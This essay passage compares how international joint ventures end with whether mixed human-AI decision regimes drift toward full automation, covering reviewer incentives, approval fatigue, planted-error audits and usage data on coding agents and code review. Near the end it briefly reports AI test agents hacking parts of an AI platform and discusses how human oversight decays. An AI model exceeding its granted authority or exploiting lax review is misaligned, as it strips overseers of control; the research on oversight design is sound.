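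Hennart, Roehl and Hagen acknowledge that a Japanese firm could keep its stake in a joint venture while applying what it learned there to a separate business, so they ran a second test. If American partners were giving away valuable knowledge, Japanese firms that first entered the United States through a joint venture should have grown faster there than those that entered alone. They found no difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the firms that took a partner may have been the ones that needed help, and equal growth could mean they got it.

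The European evidence supports the same conclusion. Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners...*, took every two-partner Japanese-European venture that was manufacturing in Europe in 1987 and followed it until 1996. Ishii and Hennart (2010), in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe*, added ventures in Japan. In both studies, the Japanese partners behaved more like firms that specialize and rely on each other than like Trojan horses. Ventures that dissolved for unrelated reasons could still count in favor of the Trojan horse theory, which strengthens the result against it.

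Dussauge and colleagues found more support for the learning explanation in alliances between competitors. Partners that contributed different skills were more likely to reorganize the alliance or take it over than partners that contributed similar ones, but the two kinds of alliance were equally likely to shut down. Learning would explain this, since a firm has more to learn from a partner with different skills. But such partners may also value the business differently, which gives one a reason to buy out the other even if neither has learned anything.

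*Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, by Konara, Stone and Mohr (2020), studied firms that were reducing their commitment to China, so it excluded 14 cases in which a foreign firm left a venture there and set up its own business in the same sector within a year. A Trojan horse would do this, but a firm might also do it to escape a bad partner. The 14 cases would have made up about 11% of the endings in the sample.

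### Partners who compete outside the venture

Rivalry can end a venture even if neither partner learns anything. If the battery maker starts selling its own electric cars, the carmaker may refuse to expand the shared plant, because cheaper batteries would also help its new competitor.

Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied electronics joint ventures and found that competition between the partners outside the venture significantly reduced its chances of survival. They also found that the causes of failure differed from the causes of buyouts by a partner.

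Rivalry's effect on the type of ending is less clear. A firm may prefer closing a plant to letting a competitor own it, but a competitor knows how to run the plant and may offer the best price for it.

In China, foreign firms were more likely to buy out their joint-venture partner when the two shared a sector, and also somewhat more likely to leave the venture. The estimates imply that a shared sector made a buyout about eight times as likely in a given year. But Konara and colleagues had only 48 buyouts in their data, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 2 to 45 times. Partners in the same sector also don't necessarily compete for the same customers.

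Sometimes rivalry helps hold a venture together. Suppose five carmakers build a charging network. None could match its coverage alone, so each has a reason to stay even though they compete for the same drivers. In a survey of Spanish firms, Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes in Joint Ventures*, found that having more partners made firms stay longer if all the partners were competitors, especially if the venture also did marketing. Otherwise, having more partners made firms leave sooner.

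The survey covered 82 stakes in joint ventures, of which 54 had ended. The partners had dissolved the venture in 24 cases, and the Spanish firm had sold its shares in 25 and bought out the other partners in only five. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal analyzed all three kinds of ending together, so their result doesn't show whether rivalry leads to buyouts or closures. Only about one in six questionnaires came back, and firms may have been less willing to answer questions about ventures that went badly.

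Park and Russo also found that the failure rate in their sample of electronics ventures rose to a peak in the middle of a venture's life and then declined, whereas in Portugal the risk of closure fell and then rose. Inkpen and Currall have suggested a sequence that would fit the electronics ventures: a honeymoon, then a critical period of low trust, and then growing trust among the partners that survive it. The Portuguese ventures were smaller and came from many industries, so the two studies may both be right, in which case we can learn little about why a venture ends from its age alone.

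### Country risk, extra partners and equal shares

Konara and colleagues followed 459 ventures in China and found that buyouts came later than departures.

| Age of the venture | Foreign partner bought the venture | Foreign partner left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | 4 | 24 |
| 4 to 8 years | 25 | 23 |
| 9 to 17 years | 19 | 15 |

Learning theory and options theory can both explain why few buyouts happened early, since a firm needs time to learn its partner's skills or find out how large the market is. The early departures seem more likely to have resulted from bad matches.

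The researchers also tested whether falling risk leads to buyouts. They combined yearly scores for economic, political and financial risk in China and measured how much the total had fallen since each venture began. A fall of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, made a foreign buyout about 2.5 times as likely in a given year. The same fall had no clear effect on departures in a venture's first year and made them less likely after that.

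This supports the options view, as Kogut's finding on market growth did. But country risk changed at the same time for every venture in China, so other changes in those years could be responsible. The study also lacked data on the ventures' performance.

If governance costs are the problem, having more partners should push a venture toward a single owner, because agreement is harder. In China, each additional partner made a foreign buyout about 1.5 times as likely but had no clear effect on departures. Konara and colleagues report that Park and Russo instead found an effect on dissolution but not on buyouts. Chung and Beamish found that ventures with more partners were less likely to end before their first major restructuring but more likely to end after it.

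If deadlock ends ventures, equal ownership should make an ending more likely, because neither partner can outvote the other. Konara and colleagues found that foreign firms were about 1.5 times as likely to leave an equally owned Chinese venture as an unequally owned one, but no more likely to buy it. They didn't know who bought the foreign firms' shares, so some of these ventures may have ended in integration, with the Chinese partner buying the shares, rather than in dissolution.

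The result also seems to conflict with the Canadian figures, in which equally owned ventures survived more often. A study of Hungarian ventures by Steensma and Lyles may help explain the disagreement. They found that unequal ownership had no effect on survival but unequal control over management made failure more likely, which goes against Killing's advice to put one parent in charge.

A partner's finances also affect whether it buys the venture or leaves. Foreign firms in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies, were about three times as likely as others to buy their Chinese ventures and about half as likely to leave. Konara and colleagues cite a similar finding by Reuer that American firms with more financial resources were more likely to buy out their partners, while firms that needed to free up money were more likely to sell. The buyer may therefore be the partner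 with more cash rather than the one that learned more.

### Volatility, opportunism and differences between partners

In *Are joint venture partners more opportunistic in a more volatile environment?*, Luo (2007) linked opportunism in 188 ventures to unverifiable information and weak law enforcement. Both links were stronger in ventures that depended heavily on the host country. Opportunism also helped explain the connection between volatility and performance.

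Williamson's theory predicts that ventures in volatile conditions will move toward a single owner if their assets are specific. Luo did not study endings, but found that volatility had a weaker effect on opportunism in fast-growing industries. Kogut found that unexpected growth made buyouts more likely. Given both findings, those buyers were probably taking advantage of the growth rather than escaping a partner that cheated.

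Cultural differences might also cause friction. According to Konara and colleagues, Hennart and Zeng (2002) found that ventures between a Japanese and an American firm had shorter lives than ventures between two Japanese firms. The difference appeared only among ventures that ended in a sale to one of the partners, not in liquidations or sales to outsiders. Friction would explain why these partners separated, but so would learning, since a Japanese firm can learn things about the United States from an American partner that another Japanese firm may not know.

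Some differences between partners seem to help. *Inter-partner differences in globalization exposure and national culture and IJV termination* (Talay, Akdeniz and colleagues, 2025) examined partners whose countries differed in their economic, political and social ties to the rest of the world. The study covered 24,957 ventures in more than 50 countries, according to Paul College's *Akdeniz Examines How Globalization Gaps Can Make or Break International Partnerships*. Differences that encouraged learning and cooperation helped, and the effects depended on how developed the host country was.

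This is by far the largest of these studies, and it suggests that learning can keep partners together, whereas a learning race should drive them apart. Both can be true if partners stay while they can still learn from each other and leave when they have finished. But Paul College reports the results for early termination as a whole, and testing the learning view requires knowing whether the partner that learned more then bought the business.

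### Telling the causes apart

Ownership records show when a partner sold, but not why, and they can't show what would have happened to the same venture under different conditions. Firms that expect to leave a venture may also choose different kinds of partners than firms that expect to stay.

Researchers could learn more by comparing ventures that began in different years. The table shows when two similar hypothetical ventures, one begun in 1994 and the other in 1998, would each end if only one cause were at work.

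| Cause | First venture ends | Second venture ends |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign partner needs six years to learn the local market | 2000 | 2004 |
| The government allows full foreign ownership in 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| The partners become competitors, in 2001 in one case and 2007 in the other | 2001 | 2007 |

If ventures tend to end at the same age, that suggests learning is the cause, though contracts with fixed exit dates could produce the same pattern. Changed conditions are a more likely cause when many ventures end in the same year. To detect rivalry, researchers need to know when each partner entered the other's markets. The causes may also combine. For example, the foreign partner in the first venture may finish learning in 2000 but wait two years to buy because the law prevents foreign buyouts until 2002.

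To measure learning directly, researchers could record each year how many of the plant's essential jobs each partner could fill with its own staff. They could check whether a partner became more self-sufficient before the venture ended, and whether that partner bought the business or started a new one. They would need the same records for ventures that survived, because if partners in those ventures had learned just as much, learning would not explain the endings.

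Events outside the partners' control would provide stronger evidence. When a government lifts ownership limits in some industries but not others, researchers can compare buyouts in the two groups before and after the change. A merger can also suddenly turn two partners into competitors for reasons unrelated to their joint venture. If rivalry breaks up ventures, those ventures should end more often than similar ones whose partners were not affected by a merger.

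Learning is harder to test this way because a partner that fears the other will learn from it may hold back its knowledge. The venture could then end after little learning, even though the fear of learning helped to end it. A company with many joint ventures could test the effect by choosing at random which ones give its partners' staff full access to its engineers, but few companies would be likely to agree to this.

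## Whether mixed human-AI decisions face the same pressures

A mixed human-AI regime is a standing division of decisions between people and an AI system, in which people can review or override the decisions. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week. An AI system approves 800 routine ones and refers the other 200 to loan officers, who see its recommendation before deciding. A manager can reverse any approval before the money goes out.

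*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common way to classify people's role. They are "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set its goals and review overall results. At the bank, the officers are in the loop for the 200 referred loans, and the manager is on the loop for the rest.

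The regime ends in full automation if the AI decides every loan and nobody can reverse it, and in human control if the officers decide every loan. Raising the number of automatic approvals from 800 to 900 changes the regime without ending it, much as partners can rewrite a joint venture's terms. An ending can be hard to see if the officers keep their formal authority but accept whatever the AI recommends, because the decisions are then automated in practice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that experts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

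### Three predictions

The argument for full automation is that human review can cost more than it saves. Suppose it costs the bank $40 to have an officer review a loan, and a wrong decision costs $2,000. On the referred loans, the officers are wrong 4% of the time and the AI would be wrong 10% of the time, so a review prevents $120 in losses on average. If the AI's error rate falls to 5%, a review prevents only $20 in losses, and the bank does better to stop reviewing even though its officers are still more accurate. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bank that keeps paying for reviews has higher costs than one that doesn't.

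The argument for a return to human control is that checking can be as much work as deciding. If a loan officer needs 25 minutes to verify the AI's reasoning and 20 to decide from scratch, the AI saves no time on any loan that somebody has to check. An officer who will take the blame for a bad loan has good reason to check thoroughly. People may also avoid AI to protect their reputations. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that remote workers followed AI recommendations less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI.

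A mixed regime could last if people and AI are good at different cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. In lending, a better AI would leave fewer uncertain cases, but the bank might then start lending to kinds of customers it used to turn away, which would create new uncertain cases. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by Fügener and colleagues in which the AI's best role, which may be none, depends on how people and AI complement each other. If so, different regimes could move in different directions.

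### What the leaders of AI companies say

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI far more capable than people. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said earlier that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well.

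Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the Axios report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei opposed letting AI govern society but favored letting it complete many tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for such tasks, he thought companies might need to slow down or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was helping to build its successors without enough human supervision.

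Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

At the bank, governing is hard to distinguish from completing a task. Approving one loan is a task, but a system that decides every loan has a lot of influence over who in a town can buy a house or start a business. A bank that hands over 1,000 of these tasks a week could end up handing over its lending policy too.

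Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). They expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it would be good. Ball rejects this view, partly because AI has displaced fewer people than those who hold it would have predicted from the abilities of today's systems. Ball conceded that the argument could prove wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. The essay version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), carries a note that the views are the author's own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

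All these executives work for companies that sell AI, and Amodei and Altman say they want fairly similar things. Their statements are weak evidence about where mixed regimes will end up, because a company may automate a decision it meant to share between humans and AI if sharing becomes too expensive.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

One such expense is keeping reviewers attentive. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes how motivating a person to look for an AI's errors becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer of them.

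Suppose a loan officer values the effort of a careful check at $1, the check always catches an error, and the bank pays a bonus only for each error found. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, the officer finds one error in every 20 checks on average, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.1% are wrong, the officer finds one in every 1,000 checks, and the bonus must be at least $1,000.

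The bank's average cost is still only 1 per check in both cases, though an officer who might do a thousand checks without being paid would probably want extra pay for the risk. The cost rises much faster if the bank pays for each correct final decision, without distinguishing the officer's work from the AI's. An officer who accepts everything unread is then paid for 95% of loans with the weaker AI and 99.9% with the stronger one. A careful check raises the chance of being paid by only 5 or 0.1 percentage points, so the payment must again be at least 20 or 1,000, but the bank now has to make it on every loan.

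| | 5% of outputs wrong | 0.1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment that makes checking worthwhile | 20 | 1,000 |
| Average cost of 1,000 checks if the bank pays for errors found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 checks if the bank pays for correct final decisions | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Bastani and Cachon's paradox concerns pay that depends on accuracy, as in the last row. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) show that if the bank uses a simple rule, such as a fixed amount per correct decision, this pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. They also prove that no rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, avoids the problem entirely. But for the more complicated rules, the minimum pay they derive for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk grows only with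 the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises 50-fold but its logarithm only 2.3-fold, so the result doesn't rule out a complicated rule that avoids much of the increase in pay. The proof also doesn't cover bonuses for confirmed corrections, which depend on what the AI recommended as well as on whether the final decision was right.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms that don't pay more may limit or delay their use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The first option moves the bank toward human control and the second is full automation, so the paradox gives a reason for mixed regimes to be fragile but doesn't predict which way they will go. The third option preserves the mixture and may also improve decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling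 Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters given a better AI assessed applications less accurately than those given a worse one.

Bastani and Cachon assume that reviewers make an effort only when they gain from it. But many loan officers and doctors care about getting decisions right, and some could lose a license for carelessness. The argument is probably strongest for repetitive work done by people with little stake in the outcome.

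### Planted errors and selective review

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to keep reviewers alert. The bank could show officers a wrong recommendation on 5% of loans for which it already knows the right answer, and pay 20 for each planted error they correct. If the officers can't tell which errors are planted, a careful check earns them 1 on average, even when the AI itself almost never makes a mistake. The bank could make up the errors or reuse real ones that people corrected in the past, which are harder to recognize. It would also have to ensure that a planted error the officer missed never became a real loan.

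Planting errors motivates reviewers but doesn't make the review worth its cost. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 loans contains about one real error in addition to the 50 planted ones. The bank pays 1,000 in bonuses to catch that one real error. If a bad loan costs the bank 500, the bank would do better to automate.

Selective review takes less effort because people check only the decisions where errors are likely. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 loans, and nine of those errors are among 100 loans that it marks as uncertain. Checking those 100 takes a tenth of the effort of checking all 1,000 and still finds nine of the errors. The smallest bonus per error found that makes checking worthwhile also falls, from 100 times the cost of checking one loan to about 11 times.

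Agarwal and colleagues' results support this approach. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and giving them AI assistance added almost nothing to the benefit of automating selectively. The Wharton summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Selective review works poorly if the AI is often wrong when it is confident, because nobody checks those errors, including the one that remains in the example.

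### Waiting for a person's consent

Like partners in a joint venture, an AI system and its reviewers can lose time when one has to wait for the other. If each of the 200 referred loans takes an officer 20 minutes, the bank needs about 67 hours of review a week. If applications rise tenfold, the AI could handle them with more computing power, but the bank would need about 667 hours of review a week unless it referred a smaller share of the loans.

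Williamson's argument applies only partly here. A loan officer can delay a loan but, unlike the battery maker asked to retool, usually can't demand more money in return. Delay still gives the bank a reason to automate, but it doesn't involve the repeated bargaining that makes delay so expensive between firms.

Reviewers may also consent too easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. The agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, and users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The partners in TNK-BP used their vetoes so forcefully that they paralyzed the board. A tired reviewer, by contrast, keeps the veto but hardly uses it, so the regime drifts toward automation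 without anyone deciding to automate.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to slow that drift. A reviewer could record a judgment before seeing the AI's, approve related actions together instead of one at a time, and take enforced breaks. The employer could also ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the output. Each of these measures would slow the work somewhat, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

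### Learning from the reviewer

When an officer corrects the AI, the bank can train the AI on the correction, which makes the officer less necessary. This resembles the learning race between alliance partners, except that only one side may be learning. The officers used to decide 1,000 loans a week and now decide 200, so they get less practice, and new officers may never learn to handle an ordinary loan.

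Mitchell and colleagues summarize the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. As people lose skills, mixed arrangements tend to move toward automation rather than back to human control. A bank that switches off its AI after ten years may have few people left who can do the work.

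Officers may foresee this and withhold what they know, as the battery maker did when it kept its engineers away from the carmaker's staff. An officer could write "too risky" next to a rejected loan and leave out the reasoning that would help train a replacement. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) models a worker who decides whether to train an AI that helps now but may take over the job later. But workers have a weaker defense than a partner firm, because an employer can record their decisions even if they don't explain them.

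The AI may also learn the wrong thing if tired reviewers approve anything that reads well and the developer treats approval as success. Training will then favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. If it occurs, the approval rate will rise and the AI will seem ready for full automation before it is.

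One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person has to authorize an agent's actions while a plan is unfolding. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This would preserve their skills, but the bank would have to pay for work the AI could have done, and it will be tempted to cut that expense when money is tight.

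### Overrides that nobody can settle

Suppose the AI recommends approving a loan and the officer rejects it. The bank will never see whether the borrower would have repaid. If officers reject 40 such loans a week, after a year the bank will have about 2,000 disputed cases and no direct evidence of who was right in any of them.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2026) analyzes this kind of problem mathematically. It finds that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because their verification is biased and they experiment too little. The bank could learn more by approving some of the disputed loans at random and seeing how many borrowers repay. It would lose money on the loans that default, and it might have trouble explaining to a regulator why it lent against its own officer's advice.

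Every applicant still gets an answer, because the bank's rules specify whose decision stands. The remaining dispute is over who should have the authority in future. It may even make a mixed regime last longer, because a manager who can't show that either the officers or the AI should decide everything has little reason to risk a change.

### Managers who cannot leave the system alone

Williamson argues that staff put in less effort when they expect a boss to interfere, and interference did frustrate Oticon's employees. AI systems don't lose motivation when a manager overrules them, so his argument doesn't apply to them.

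Managers may still interfere, sometimes for reasons other than improving the decision. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision maker who, other things being equal, prefers the AI's recommendations to be wrong, because this affirms the person's superiority or lets the AI share the blame. A manager with such motives might keep a mixed regime going in order to have an AI to correct or blame.

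Williamson's argument applies better to the bank's promises to its own staff. Suppose the bank tells its officers that they will always decide the difficult loans. The officers know it can break that promise whenever a better AI becomes available, so they have less reason to spend years learning to judge those loans. Their decisions get worse, which strengthens the case for automating them. The chef in Hart and Moore's example didn't take cooking lessons for a similar reason, expecting to receive too small a share of the lessons' value.

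### The AI owns no shares

The bank's AI has none of a joint venture partner's legal rights, so it can't hold out for a better price or trigger a buy-sell clause. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyzes AI agents using agency law and the economics of principals and agents, both of which deal with someone who acts on another's behalf. Such a person's position is closer to an employee's than to a co-owner's.

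But an AI can cause trouble without having legal rights. According to The Harvard Crimson, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI, in July 2026. Anthropic said in response to the Axios report that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This training would hardly be needed if AI systems always stayed within the authority people gave them.

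The bank can also change the division of decisions by order. It could raise the number of automatic approvals from 800 to 900 on Monday and lower it to 700 on Friday, whereas a carmaker in a joint venture would have to persuade its partner to make such a change. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) treats the division as a choice made by a principal. Since the bank can easily correct a poor division, it has less need to abandon mixed decision-making altogether. It can also automate a little more every month without ever defending a decision to automate everything.

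The law limits this freedom in some places. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override their outputs. Such a rule can preserve a mixed regime that the bank would otherwise end, as Chinese ownership rules preserved some joint ventures, but it can't ensure that the reviewers pay attention.

The comparison with alliances holds best for delay and one-sided learning, because neither depends on who owns what. Unreliable promises are still a problem for the staff, but not for the AI. Deadlock and hard bargaining over profits mostly don't apply, at least between the officers and the AI.

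These pressures can return if the bank gets its AI from another company, because the vendor is a separate owner with its own profits to protect. Suppose the bank replaces most of its officers, and hiring and training new ones would cost $4 million. The vendor could then raise its prices by up to $4 million in total before going back to human decisions became cheaper for the bank. This dependence is an ordinary case of asset specificity, and it is much smaller if the bank can easily switch to another vendor. The vendor may also use the officers' corrections to improve the system it sells to competing banks, which is appropriation if the contract didn't allow it.

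This partnership can end without settling who decides the loans. If the bank buys the vendor, the AI has a single owner, but the officers may keep reviewing 200 loans a week. If the bank changes vendors, the old alliance dissolves, but the new system may take over the same 800 loans. Evidence about how firms end their alliances therefore helps predict whether the bank will keep its vendor more than it helps predict how the officers and the AI will divide the loans.

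## What has happened to mixed human-AI arrangements

Most records of people and AI systems sharing decisions cover less than three years, and many come from companies that sell AI. Still, they are more direct evidence of where such arrangements are heading than anything firms do with joint ventures.

Three changes are easy to confuse in these records. The bank could raise its automatic approvals from 800 loans a week to 900, which changes who decides. It could keep asking its officers to sign off on the other 200 while they accept whatever the AI recommends, which leaves them a formal role without influence. Or the AI could take over checking payslips while the officers interview applicants, which changes how they divide the work. In each case, a survey would show the AI doing more. The bank could tell the changes apart by planting a wrong recommendation and seeing what happens to it.

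| What changes at the bank | What happens to the planted error |
|---|---|
| The AI decides 100 more loans alone | The officers never see it |
| Officers sign off without reading | The officers see it and approve it |
| The AI checks payslips and officers interview applicants | The officers catch it only if it comes up in an interview |

### Coding agents and the people who approve their actions

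Software has the best usage records because coding agents log what they do. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

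Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Four extra interruptions per 100 turns may not make up for the individual approvals those users no longer give.

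The figures may also overstate how much any one person changes. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These users may have liked automation from the start, and people who disliked it may have quit early. The same kind of sorting made Portuguese joint ventures appear to grow safer with age.

Anthropic's own staff provide somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions probably fell partly because staff had less to correct.

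People supervise complicated work less closely than simple work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. Some customers may review the finished work instead, but Anthropic can't see whether they do.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that its agent no longer asks users to approve most actions. An automated check now blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and allows the rest. Users can switch back, and the agent resumes asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

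Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that approving requests had become a habit for users, who approved 97% of them. That rate proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

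The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If either a person or the check could block a command, 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. By this measure, people's approval had lost nearly all its influence before Anthropic removed it. The new default may therefore have changed very little in practice, although it looks like a large shift in who decides.

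Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents run longer, and the testers, who had none of their own work at risk, might have been more careful with their employer's database. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. People seem to still influence what the agent tries to do, but to have lost interest in how it does it.

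### Who reviews the code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when it labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

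| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People now review more than twice as many changes as they used to, but the company makes more than three times as many. For every 100 changes it used to make, people reviewed 89. It now makes 310, of which people review about 211, so the number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 99.

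Nearly a third of code changes now go through without a human reviewer, which changes who decides. The remaining reviews also contain fewer comments, which suggests that reviewers have less influence, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and silently approved roughly twice as many.

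The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that the measure would miss outages, undetected defects and code that is harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may have adopted it more slowly. Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate and was still ahead when the study ended.

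### From solving problems to checking solutions

Choosing what to investigate may not be a safer job for people than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

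The true advantage could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.37 times. The problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which many research questions lack. The 24 experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study doesn't show whether an expert working with the model would beat the model alone. It measures how tempting it is to automate, but not how many laboratories have done so.

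Mathematics offers examples of the handover. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) described a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight connecting all the points in a network. Researchers had looked for an algorithm this fast for decades.

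The three wrote that AI had generated their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the work. This reverses the arrangement Aaronson had described a year earlier, in which the expert did the work and the AI helped.

People may not keep doing the checking either. The same post describes Anthropic and OpenAI releasing AI proofs of a famous conjecture in complexity theory, in a form that software can verify to a higher standard than journals normally require. People still write the explanations and often choose the question. These few spectacular results show how quickly a division of work between mathematicians and AI can become outdated, though not how most mathematicians divide their work with AI.

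Chess players went through a slower version of this. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that grandmasters with computers also entered, and Kasparov credited how well the amateurs managed their machines. For some years, a person with a program could beat a program alone, but then the programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, top-level games now nearly always end in draws, which leaves a human partner little to add.

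Yet a great many people still play each other without computers, because they enjoy the game and not just the best moves. Human control can last when people value it for its own sake. Few banks would keep loan officers for that reason, but some customers want to talk to a person.

### Klarna's reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" and said customers should always be able to reach a human. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company was recruiting.

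Klarna's reversal on AI customer service was much smaller than it sounded. The pilot had two freelance agents at the time, and Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left. Its customer service had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was already outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" it hoped the freelancers would eventually replace. Klarna called the pilot "not a step back from automation" in a statement quoted in Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

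Automation then continued, and by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but active users rose 32% over the same period, so spending per user fell by about 10%. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Klarna had more than halved its workforce since 2022 and expected it to keep shrinking as people left.

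The tasks that people and Klarna's chatbot share seem to have changed. The chatbot handled about two-thirds of inquiries in 2025, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester expected simple questions to become fully automated while complicated ones went to people. Customers' right to ask for a human limits automation, but it costs Klarna less as fewer customers use it.

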